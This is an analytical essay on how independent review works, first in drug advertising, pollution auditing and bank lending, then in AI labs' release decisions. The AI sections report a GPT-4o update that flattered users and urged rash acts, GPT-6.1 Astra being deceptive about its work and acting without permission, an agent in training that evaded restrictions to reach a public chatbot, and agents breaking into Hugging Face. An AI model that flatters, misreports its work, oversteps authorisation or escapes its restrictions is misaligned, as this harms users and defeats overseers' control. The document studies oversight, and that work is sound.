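The Supreme Court has protected truthful commercial speech since a 1976 case about advertising prescription drug prices. Under the test from a later case, *Central Hudson*, a government that restricts lawful, non-misleading advertising must show that it has a substantial interest in doing so, that the restriction directly serves that interest, and that it goes no further than necessary. Lawyers who spoke to Eglovitch expected the industry to argue that the rule is a ban in practice and fails this test.

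The government could reasonably reply that it would be requiring companies to say more, and that courts are usually more tolerant of rules that add facts to an advertisement. But courts do not extend that tolerance to disclosures so burdensome that they stop the advertising, and the FDA's own forecast of "cessation" will make the reply harder to defend.

The forecast matters more because the FDA's earlier work suggests that the longer summary may not help viewers. More than ten years ago, the agency advised companies to list only the most important risks in print advertisements for consumers, not every risk. In *Coming Soon*, Levy and Wasserstein (2026) reasonably ask why a list too long to read would work better read aloud. Cober cited a 2018 study in which FDA staff found that telling consumers where to find more information did not harm their understanding of a drug's risks and benefits.

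Sidley found a sharper conflict in an FDA letter from March 2026. A commercial for a diabetes drug had claimed "the most FDA-approved uses" in its class, which the FDA said implied that the drug was better than its rivals. In a 2005 letter about the allergy drug Zyrtec, the agency had accepted an almost identical claim as truthful.

Sidley advises drug companies, and it understates the FDA's case here. A true statement can mislead, as the heart tablet's headline did, and having more approved uses does not make a drug work better for any one of them. Sidley itself mentions FDA experiments in which comparisons of approved uses made people think an invented drug worked better. The effect appeared only in the video advertisements, so it is weaker as general evidence, but the 2026 letter was about a video. It is harder to defend the FDA's complaint that the character representing the drug wore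 a bright orange shirt and the one representing its rivals a dull gray one.

The FDA may change its position. But a company's regulatory reviewer works largely from the agency's past letters, and if those stop being reliable, the reviewer has much less to show a brand team that wants to publish.

### Political direction

A drug company's commercial managers have no authority over the FDA's reviewers, but the President and the health secretary do. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had called for a ban on drug advertising before taking office. The White House, his department and the FDA announced the campaign together, and the agency signed and released the 40 untitled letters within about 15 minutes, shortly after 5 p.m.

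An elected government can legitimately want stricter enforcement, and political leaders can correct an agency that has grown too close to the industry. Enforcement had become very weak. Alves and colleagues cite research that found 55% of the claims in television drug advertisements from 2008 to 2010 potentially misleading.

But pressure to send many letters can distort review, much as a bonus for speed does. Mintz thought some letters lacked strong analytical justification. Levy (2025), in *FDA's Crackdown on Deceptive Ads*, traced the social media figures in the announcement to studies of posts from 2013 and 2014 and of YouTube videos from one month in 2009. The FDA would not accept such evidence from a drug company. Levy also asked why the office that reviews the advertisements had lost so many staff that April if the advertisements were so worrying.

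A government friendlier to the industry could also press the FDA to go easier on companies, and no reporting line inside the agency would prevent that. Requiring the FDA to give reasons would help under either kind of government, because a company can contest a letter that sets out which rule it broke and why, no matter who wanted the letter sent. The untitled letters of 9 September cited no specific provision of the law or the advertising regulations, except for those about one drug.

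## Evidence that review works and that independence changes decisions

Review takes a company time and money, and keeping reviewers apart from sales takes more. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how much misleading material gets past reviewers, and partly on whether reviewers decide differently when they do not depend on sales. Studies of drug promotion help answer the first question. Studies of pollution audits in India and mortgage lending in Europe provide good causal evidence on the second, though applying it to drug companies requires some care.

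### Breaches in the UK and Sweden

Industry bodies in the UK and Sweden rule on complaints about drug promotion. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, counted the rulings from 2004 to 2012. The PMCPA found breaches in 597 UK cases and its Swedish counterparts in 536, an average of more than one a week in each country. Most violations involved misleading promotion. The bodies treated 17% of the UK cases and 19% of the Swedish ones as particularly serious, and seven companies each committed more than ten serious violations.

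Much of this material had presumably passed internal review, since the UK code still required two signatures at the time. Some cases concerned things a signatory would never see, such as how a sales representative behaved, but nearly half involved information, claims or comparisons that companies had published.

In 33 UK cases, a company broke an undertaking, usually by repeating something it had promised to stop after an earlier ruling. Catching this takes very little scientific judgement, but the reviewer must carefully check the material against an up-to-date list of forbidden claims. More independence would not help a reviewer without that list.

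Sweden and the UK found their cases in very different ways. Swedish companies must send their promotional material to an examiner, who is a doctor, and the examiner's own monitoring produced 47% of all Swedish complaints. In the UK, monitoring by the PMCPA produced two complaints in nine years, so the UK total depends almost entirely on whether someone else noticed a problem and complained.

Swedish companies submitted 4,693 copies in 2004 and 2,715 in 2012, while the examiner and the appeal committee found 47 to 73 breaches a year, or perhaps one or two per hundred items. Breaches fell by 23% over the period, but submissions fell by about 41%, so breaches per item rose by roughly 30%. This suggests that companies were promoting less but had not become more careful.

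Drug companies had little financial reason to take more care. From 2009 to 2012, they paid charges of about €140 per million euros of sales in Sweden and about €51 per million in the UK.

### Off-label promotion in the UK

*Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* (Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari, 2016) examined 74 UK cases of off-label promotion from 2003 to 2012, which involved 43 companies and 65 drugs. Some of the mistakes are hard to excuse. Napp advertised "Straightforward dosing" for its opioid OxyContin and suggested a starting dose for patients with kidney or liver impairment, although doctors were not supposed to give the drug to patients with severe impairment. At a meeting of the British Pain Society, Grünenthal displayed a poster concluding that its drug Versatis "has an 'off-label' use", a statement that any reviewer who read it should have objected to.

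Medical staff sometimes took part in improper promotion. After reports of side effects in trials of a competitor's multiple sclerosis drug, Serono's medical director for northern Europe signed a company letter encouraging the doctors running those trials to switch patients to Serono's own drug, Rebif. The material implied that Rebif suited all patients with the disease, which went beyond its label.

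Nearly all of the 74 UK cases involved printed material, and competitors made 57% of the complaints. US whistleblowers, by contrast, described campaigns with many parts that outsiders could not see. In eight of the UK cases, the company had promoted the same drug for the same off-label use as in a US whistleblower case, but the UK ruling typically dealt with only one or a few printed claims.

The explanation from Vilhelmsson and colleagues is more convincing than the possibility that companies behave better in the UK. The PMCPA decides cases on what the two sides send it and does not investigate for itself, and most complaints come from outside the company. Competitors can read a journal advertisement, but they cannot listen in when a medical liaison steers a doctor towards an off-label use, as liaisons did with Neurontin.

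### Antidepressant advertisements in Sweden

Zetterqvist and Mulinari (2013), in *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*, collected every antidepressant advertisement in Sweden's main medical journal from 1994 to 2003, so they could calculate how often the advertisements were misleading. Of the 722 advertisements, 247 (34%) contained something that the industry's own bodies ruled to be a breach.

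The 722 advertisements were repeat printings of 124 different ones, and the 247 breaches came from only 23 rulings, about eleven printings for each. So a third of the printings being in breach does not mean that reviewers got a third of their decisions wrong. On average, 15 weeks passed between the first printing and the ruling, and in a quarter of cases it took 47 weeks or more. One wrongly approved advertisement could therefore mislead doctors many times before anybody stopped it, which is a good argument for careful review before publication.

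The true share of misleading advertisements was probably higher than 34%, because the study counted only the breaches that the industry bodies had identified, and those bodies repeatedly failed to challenge misleading claims. For example, some advertisements claimed that at least 70% of patients responded to the drug. In the trials that companies had submitted to the Swedish regulator, the average response rate was 48% on antidepressants and 32% on placebo.

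The fines came to about €108,000 over ten years and added an average of 11% to the cost of each offending advertisement, which a marketing department could easily afford. These figures are old and cover one class of drugs at a time of intense advertising, so they are a poor guide to promotion in general.

### Complaints in Canada

Canada's PAAB also rules on complaints, including those about material it did not review in advance. This allows a rough comparison between reviewed and unreviewed material. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* (Lexchin, 2023) analysed 41 complaints to PAAB from 2012 to 2021. PAAB upheld 81 of the 114 allegations they contained.

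Only 12 of the 41 complaints concerned material that PAAB had reviewed in advance; the other 29 concerned material that had skipped the review. Companies sent PAAB about 79,000 submissions over those ten years, so there was roughly one complaint about reviewed material for every 6,600 submissions.

These figures suggest that advance review works, but there are other possible explanations. A competitor may see little point in asking PAAB to condemn an advertisement that PAAB has just approved. The figures also leave out any complaints that companies settled between themselves, and nobody knows how much unreviewed material was in circulation. None of the 41 complaints came from PAAB's own monitoring or from inside a company.

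Lexchin concludes that the Canadian codes are ineffective at controlling promotion. The weak penalties support this, but the small number of complaints could mean either that companies comply or that nobody is checking, as Lexchin partly acknowledges.

Lexchin also gives more recent figures for other countries. The PMCPA received 367 complaints from 2018 to 2020 and upheld 242, or about 66%, about the same proportion as in 2004–2012. Australia's industry association received seven complaints in two years. Complaining is probably easier, or more customary, in the UK, since Australian promotion is unlikely to be that much cleaner.

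### What the counts leave out

Suppose marketers at one company write 200 misleading drafts a year and its reviewers stop 190 of them. At another company, marketers write only ten misleading drafts, and the reviewers approve them all. Each company publishes ten misleading pieces. If outsiders report half of these, each company has five breaches on its record, even though only the first company's reviewers stopped any misleading drafts.

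To tell the two companies apart, a researcher would need the rejected drafts, which companies have little reason to share. A researcher would also need to find unreported breaches, for example by having independent experts assess a random sample of published material.

None of the four studies recorded who managed the reviewers or how companies paid them. The studies show that plenty of misleading material gets past internal review, but not whether less would get past reviewers who were independent of sales. A direct test would compare companies with different reporting lines or, better still, randomly assign promotional pieces within one company to reviewers who answer to different managers. Researchers have done something close to this with pollution auditors.

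### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already included some safeguards, such as limiting an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and allowing the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

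These safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently no longer took every measurement.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In 2009 and 2010, 240 plants kept the old system, and the other 233 had a new one with four changes:

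- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- **Pay.** A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- **Rechecking.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- **Accuracy bonus.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

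Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). When the engineers rechecked, they found that 59% did. The auditors had a favourite kind of false reading, which was just under the limit and so unlikely to attract attention:

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
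| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new system, which could no longer choose or pay their auditors. The improvement therefore did not come from hiring better or more honest auditors.

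Plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. This estimate is less certain than the change in reporting because it depends partly on a few control plants with extreme readings. Capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

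This is strong evidence that depending on a client affects what an auditor reports. The closest equivalent in drug promotion is a law firm that the brand team hires to review its leaflets and can drop next year. A salaried reviewer is under less immediate pressure, because companies do not usually replace staff over a disagreement. Gujarat's old system was also thoroughly corrupt, which left a lot of room for improvement, so the effect would probably be smaller in a company whose reviewers are mostly honest.

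Emissions also have a true value that somebody else can measure, whereas a second reviewer who disagrees with the first about "Live Lighter" may just have a different opinion. The result applies best to the parts of review with a clear answer, such as whether a reference supports a number or whether the label covers the patients in a photograph.

3ie, which funds such research, attributes part of the reform's success to local conditions. Gujarat's courts had a history of supervising pollution control, and the regulator, the plants and the auditors broadly agreed that the old system was not working. A drug company's managers may be less willing to admit that their review committee is not working.

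### Assignment, pay and rechecking

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, though there are some clues. Every plant in the new system got all the changes, because the researchers had too few plants to test each change separately.

Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the start, a year before the accuracy bonus existed. Some combination of random assignment, central pay and rechecking must therefore have worked without the bonus. When the bonus began, reported pollution at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the start of that year.

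The evidence for rechecking is weaker. Late in the experiment, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the old system, which the auditors there had not expected. Auditors whose work had just been rechecked became more accurate at other plants under the old system, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

There is no separate estimate for assignment and central pay, but Duflo and colleagues argue plausibly that each part of the reform depends on the others. If a central fund pays auditors but plants still choose them, lenient auditors get more work. If the regulator assigns auditors but lets plants negotiate the fee, the fee may not cover the measurements. Rechecking alone is weak while plants can reward leniency. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when there was a reasonable chance of an audit.

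A drug company could copy most of this package cheaply. It could give review a separate budget, use a rota to assign promotional pieces to qualified reviewers, and recheck a sample of their decisions. Whoever rechecks the sample should not know the original verdict. Any one of these measures alone may achieve little.

Checking more often is probably not a good substitute for independence. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) describes a separate part of the Gujarat project, in which the regulator's inspectors visited some plants 3.1 times a year instead of 1.4. They cited those plants for more than twice as many violations, but the regulator imposed hardly any more of its costly penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly. The pollution result was preliminary and imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.26 standard deviations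 to a rise of 0.06, so the extra inspections could have worked as well as the audit reform. But a weaker effect would make sense, because plants could ignore a citation that led to no penalty. A brand team can likewise ignore a reviewer's comments if nobody has to act on them.

In 2015, Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors mandatory (J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random selection, and prohibit auditors from having personal or financial links with the projects they audit (Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not mention the conflict of interest that arises from who pays the auditors (Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution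 authorities*, 2025), which may be a serious gap.

### Risk managers at a European bank

Mortgage lending is closer to promotional review, because the person who wants the deal and the person who can refuse it work for the same company. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank rewarded loan officers for the volume they lent. Its risk managers received a fixed salary and had the final say on riskier applications.

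Comparing loans with and without a risk manager would be misleading, because risk managers saw the worst applications. Berg's 2014 working paper instead compares borrowers with adjacent risk ratings. The bank graded each borrower by computer, with higher numbers meaning more risk. From May 2009, for mortgages worth 90% to 100% of the property, a loan officer could approve a borrower rated 5 alone, but a borrower rated 6 needed a risk manager's approval. Borrowers rated 6 should have defaulted slightly more often, but only 2.54% of them defaulted within two years, compared with 4.36% of those rated 5.

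Berg also compared loans before and after May 2009, when the bank began requiring a risk manager's approval for more types of loan. The odds of default on those types fell by almost 60% relative to loans whose rules had not changed. By either method, involving a risk manager cut defaults by more than half.

The risk managers did this while approving about 80% of the applications they saw. In slides from May 2014, Berg compares them to the devil's advocate, the church official who argued against proposed saints. This official had different incentives from the others, not more knowledge, and seldom needed to block anyone because people behaved better when they expected a challenge. If promotional review works the same way, a committee that refuses few pieces may still be doing its job, since marketers will have dropped their worst ideas before submitting them.

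The study is good evidence that review works, but weaker evidence that independence matters. Berg compared a loan officer working alone with a loan officer and a risk manager working together. A second loan officer, also paid by volume, might have prevented some of the same defaults just by looking again. Berg found that the effect was no larger when the loan officer was inexperienced, which makes it less likely that risk managers were just better at the job. But to isolate the effect of independence, the bank would have had to pay some risk managers by volume too.

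Loan officers could not choose a lenient risk manager, because each officer always dealt with the same one. The bank also expected risk managers to accept a certain share of applications, which discouraged them from refusing everything to protect themselves.

The main difference is that promotional reviewers get less feedback. A bank finds out within a couple of years which borrowers have stopped paying, and this bank blamed risk managers when defaults were too high. A drug company may never learn that a leaflet led a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. Its reviewers have less chance to learn from their mistakes and less reason to fear them, so halving the number of misleading claims is probably too much to expect.

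Even good independent reviewers refuse many sound cases. Berg's rough calculation implies that about 10% of the rejected borrowers near the cut-off would have defaulted within two years, while about 90% would have kept paying. (The working paper prints a default rate of 15%, but its formula gives 10%.) Rejecting them still made financial sense, because the bank earned only about 1% a year on each loan and could lose far more on a default. Whether a drug company should accept so many wrong refusals depends on how much harm a misleading claim does compared with the benefit of a useful one.

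### How pay affects judgement

Another lending study comes closer to changing only the decision-maker's incentives. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards*, Agarwal and Ben-David found that rewarding loan officers for volume increased defaults by 28%. These officers relied more on their own discretion, but their risk assessments did not help predict default, and default rates were materially higher among the loans they approved on discretion. The equivalent of those loans in promotional review would be slogans whose acceptability is arguable.

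People in this position may not realize that they are biased. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2002 argument by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, an honest reviewer with a sales bonus may believe that a doubtful claim is fair. Training and threats would then do little good, and the company would have to remove the bonus.

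The Gujarat experiment is not a good test of this theory, because auditors who reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59% were not fooling themselves. Many had not taken the measurements at all. Cole et al. (2011) designed a more relevant experiment with loan officers, meant to resemble how banks in an emerging market approve loans with little documentation. Later results showed that officers with strong incentives to approve loans also systematically gave applicants better risk ratings. The incentive may have changed how risky the applicants seemed to them, or they may have adjusted the ratings to justify approving the loans. Either way, the written assessment was no longer reliable. A medical reviewer's comments could become unreliable in the same way, and a manager who later read the file would find a reasonable case for approval.

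Delaying part of the loan officers' pay reduced the harm from incentives that rewarded loan volume over loan quality. Drug companies could do something similar with clawbacks, but these only work if somebody eventually discovers the bad decision.

Griffin and Tang (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two teams at a credit-rating agency that assessed the same kind of complex security. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. The comparison is similar to one between reviewers inside and outside the commercial chain. But staff were not randomly assigned to the teams, so the surveillance team may also have had better information or more skill.

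### Getting round a fixed rule

Replacing judgement with a fixed test does not necessarily stop pay from distorting decisions. Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied loans whose approval depended entirely on a computed score. Loan officers paid by volume learned to enter an application several times with different information until it passed. The more attempts an application had needed, the more likely the borrower was to default.

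A brand team could do the same with an AI tool that checks drafts. If the tool flags the headline "Cuts heart attacks by a third", the team can reword it until the warning disappears, without making the leaflet any fairer. The company should therefore keep every version and show the human reviewer how many attempts each headline took to pass, so the reviewer can look more closely at headlines that took many.

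## Who decides inside AI companies whether a model is fit for release

AI companies also review their own products before releasing them. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff test a new model, and senior people decide whether to release it to users and on what conditions. OpenAI has published the most detail about this decision, which its chief executive makes on the advice of reviewers.

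The tests check for dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help somebody build a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour by the model, such as flattering users, lying about its work or doing things nobody authorised. OpenAI had formal rules for stopping a release over dangerous capabilities well before it had them for behaviour like flattery.

### OpenAI: an advisory group without a veto

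OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, each with a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too.

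The release decision takes five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, including work by outside experts.
3. For a model that has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
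4. The group recommends release, more testing, or stronger safeguards.
5. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or somebody the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

The group cannot block a release. Leadership may decide without it, and the framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also controls the resources for carrying out the framework and appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. If a member displeased the chief executive, leadership could decline to reappoint them when their term ended.

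The framework does not cover members' pay or who manages them in their ordinary jobs. Since the members come from different departments, some may run teams that want the model released.

OpenAI's rules on records are better. The company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. For major releases, it also promises to publish the reasoning behind the decision. But if the chief executive rejects the group's advice, no rule specifically requires the company to disclose that.

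OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee could also delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the framework doesn't require the committee's consent before a release, so the directors have to learn of a problem in time and choose to act.

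New laws have not changed who decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that justification might no longer hold. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, but the framework still refers readers to the 2025 procedure for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

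### Tests that can stop a model

OpenAI's own staff do most of the testing. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public safety report on a model from September, lists tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings and is honest with users when its search tool is broken. OpenAI also simulated its employees' coding work to forecast how the model would misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, ran further alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend.

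Some of these checks now happen before employees can use a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". A blocking test gives reviewers more power than a recommendation does, because the model is held back by default. How much more depends on who sets the pass mark and who can waive it.

OpenAI tightened its safety rules in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing needs. Amelia Glaese said that employees could not proceed with their work until training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after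 AI agents hacked startup*. Glaese is vice president of research and safety, so the same executive seems to be responsible for both progress and caution.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done at the time. On 3 September 2026 the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It released the model anyway, presumably having settled on safeguards by then. But the advisory group can also only recommend changes to the framework, so unless the board steps in, the chief executive makes the final decision on both what the rules are and whether a model meets them.

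### Anthropic: the chief executive, an officer and a trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, often revises its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The document lists five versions between February and July of that year.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff reported on a model's capabilities, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" together decided whether it had reached a capability threshold and whether to release it. They had to share their decision with the board. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to ignore or remove, but also has a large financial stake in the company.

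The earliest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gave these decision-makers less discretion. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

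The change has some merit, since a threshold written in 2023 might stop a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. But an employee who wants to stop a release can point to a fixed rule, even when arguing with the chief executive. Without one, the employee has to win the argument on judgement, against people who can see what a delay would cost.

One of Anthropic's safeguards is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The plan was for them to elect a majority of the board within four years. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, the company's assessments of the dangers of its models. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust must approve them.

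None of these powers lets the trustees veto a particular release. To stop one, they would have to persuade the company or work through the directors they elect, which may be too slow if the launch is only days away.

### Google DeepMind: several councils

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, among nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds. The February 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* required a response plan for a model that came close to a threshold. The plan then went for approval to corporate bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or a compliance council at Google. The wording left it unclear which council made the final decision, or whether one could overrule another.

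Google's 2025 reports on Gemini describe "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the model's development team run to inform the release decision. The testers share general findings with the developers but keep the test questions secret so that the developers cannot train the model to pass. This arrangement does not separate the testers from managers who want the product launched.

Neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have published how it pays the people who test its models, or whether bonuses or shares give those people a stake in launches.

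### The safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

A review procedure can't protect anyone from a model that a company releases without it. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. People have disputed whether several versions of GPT-4 went through the board.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

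The other disputes took place inside OpenAI, and the evidence is more one-sided. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an extract from a book by Keach Hagey. According to the extract, chief executive Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. The extract also reports that Altman later told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review, and that OpenAI's top lawyer told Murati this was not true.

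A misunderstanding is possible in both cases. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the directors' brief removal of Altman in November 2023 and concluded that concerns about product safety were not the reason for it. That conclusion does not settle what Altman said about the approvals. A director should not have to ask for proof that a review took place. If the release system had blocked any release without an approval on file, nobody would have had to rely on anyone's word.

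### April 2025: the update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had gone through review, and some reviewers had reservations about it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

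OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

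The checks before launch gave mixed results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None |

The lack of a test for sycophancy is surprising, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Staff had also discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

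OpenAI had to decide whether to launch the update when its metrics were good but a few experts were uneasy. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI uses "we" throughout and does not say who made the decision or whether the testers could appeal.

The testers' objection was also rather vague. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. An executive weighing good test results against "slightly off" could in good faith have thought the launch reasonable. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers. They may have been close to the team that built the update, though the account does not cover that.

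The user trial was a poor way to settle the argument because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, then measured its success partly by counting them. If the training had taught the model to flatter people, flattery would also tend to improve its results in the trial. Adding more users would have made those results more precise but no less biased.

Averages can also hide rare harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the update pushed one user in 10,000 into a rash decision. A trial with 50,000 people would include about five of them, too few to noticeably change the average rating. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If all of them had used the new version, it would have pushed 50,000 people into rash decisions.

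OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The ability to withdraw a bad update from everyone in a day is a great advantage, but it doesn't help a user who has already taken the model's advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which examines the episode, was prompted by a New York Times article about people who had spiralled after asking a chatbot questions.

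Before this update, OpenAI's blocking safety tests mostly dealt with malicious users. It measured deception and hallucination (confident false statements) largely to track progress, not to stop a launch. Afterwards it promised to:

- treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch;
- block on the strength of testers' impressions, even when user trials look good;
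- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before the general launch.

The second promise matters most, because it would have changed the decision in April. Somebody must still decide how much unease among testers is enough to stop a release, and OpenAI does not say that the testers can veto one.

### September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later OpenAI did cancel the release of a model because of its behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra was due to launch in October 2026 in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release over concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing.

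In an interview for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for the decision. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

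The model was better in other ways, including writing and completing harder tasks from start to finish without help. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Laziness and overreach may be hard to fix together, because a model that keeps trying when a task gets difficult may also keep trying when it meets a restriction it should obey. Customers pay for persistence, so what would sell conflicted with what was safe.

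It is unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but the press accounts attribute it only to OpenAI. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designated person would have decided, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. But the framework's thresholds are for dangerous capabilities, and Jain's objections were about honesty and permission. The decision may instead have come through the separate review of model behaviour that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update. If Jain's team refused and that was enough to stop the release, OpenAI's behaviour reviewers have a veto in practice. But Altman may have weighed their concerns and agreed, in which case nobody yet knows what would happen if he disagreed.

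The circumstances also made refusing easier. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to be offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and some other work with its most powerful models. On the day the Journal's story appeared, the UK AI Security Institute published tests in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than older models to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks. A chief executive who cared only about the company's reputation might well have held the new model back.

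OpenAI also gave up little by cancelling the release. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its next release on 17 November, weeks after the cancelled model's planned October launch. So the case shows that OpenAI will cancel a release over behaviour when a better model is close and outsiders are watching. It would be stronger evidence about the reviewers if they had stopped a model that the company badly needed while few outsiders were watching, but the public might never hear of such a case.

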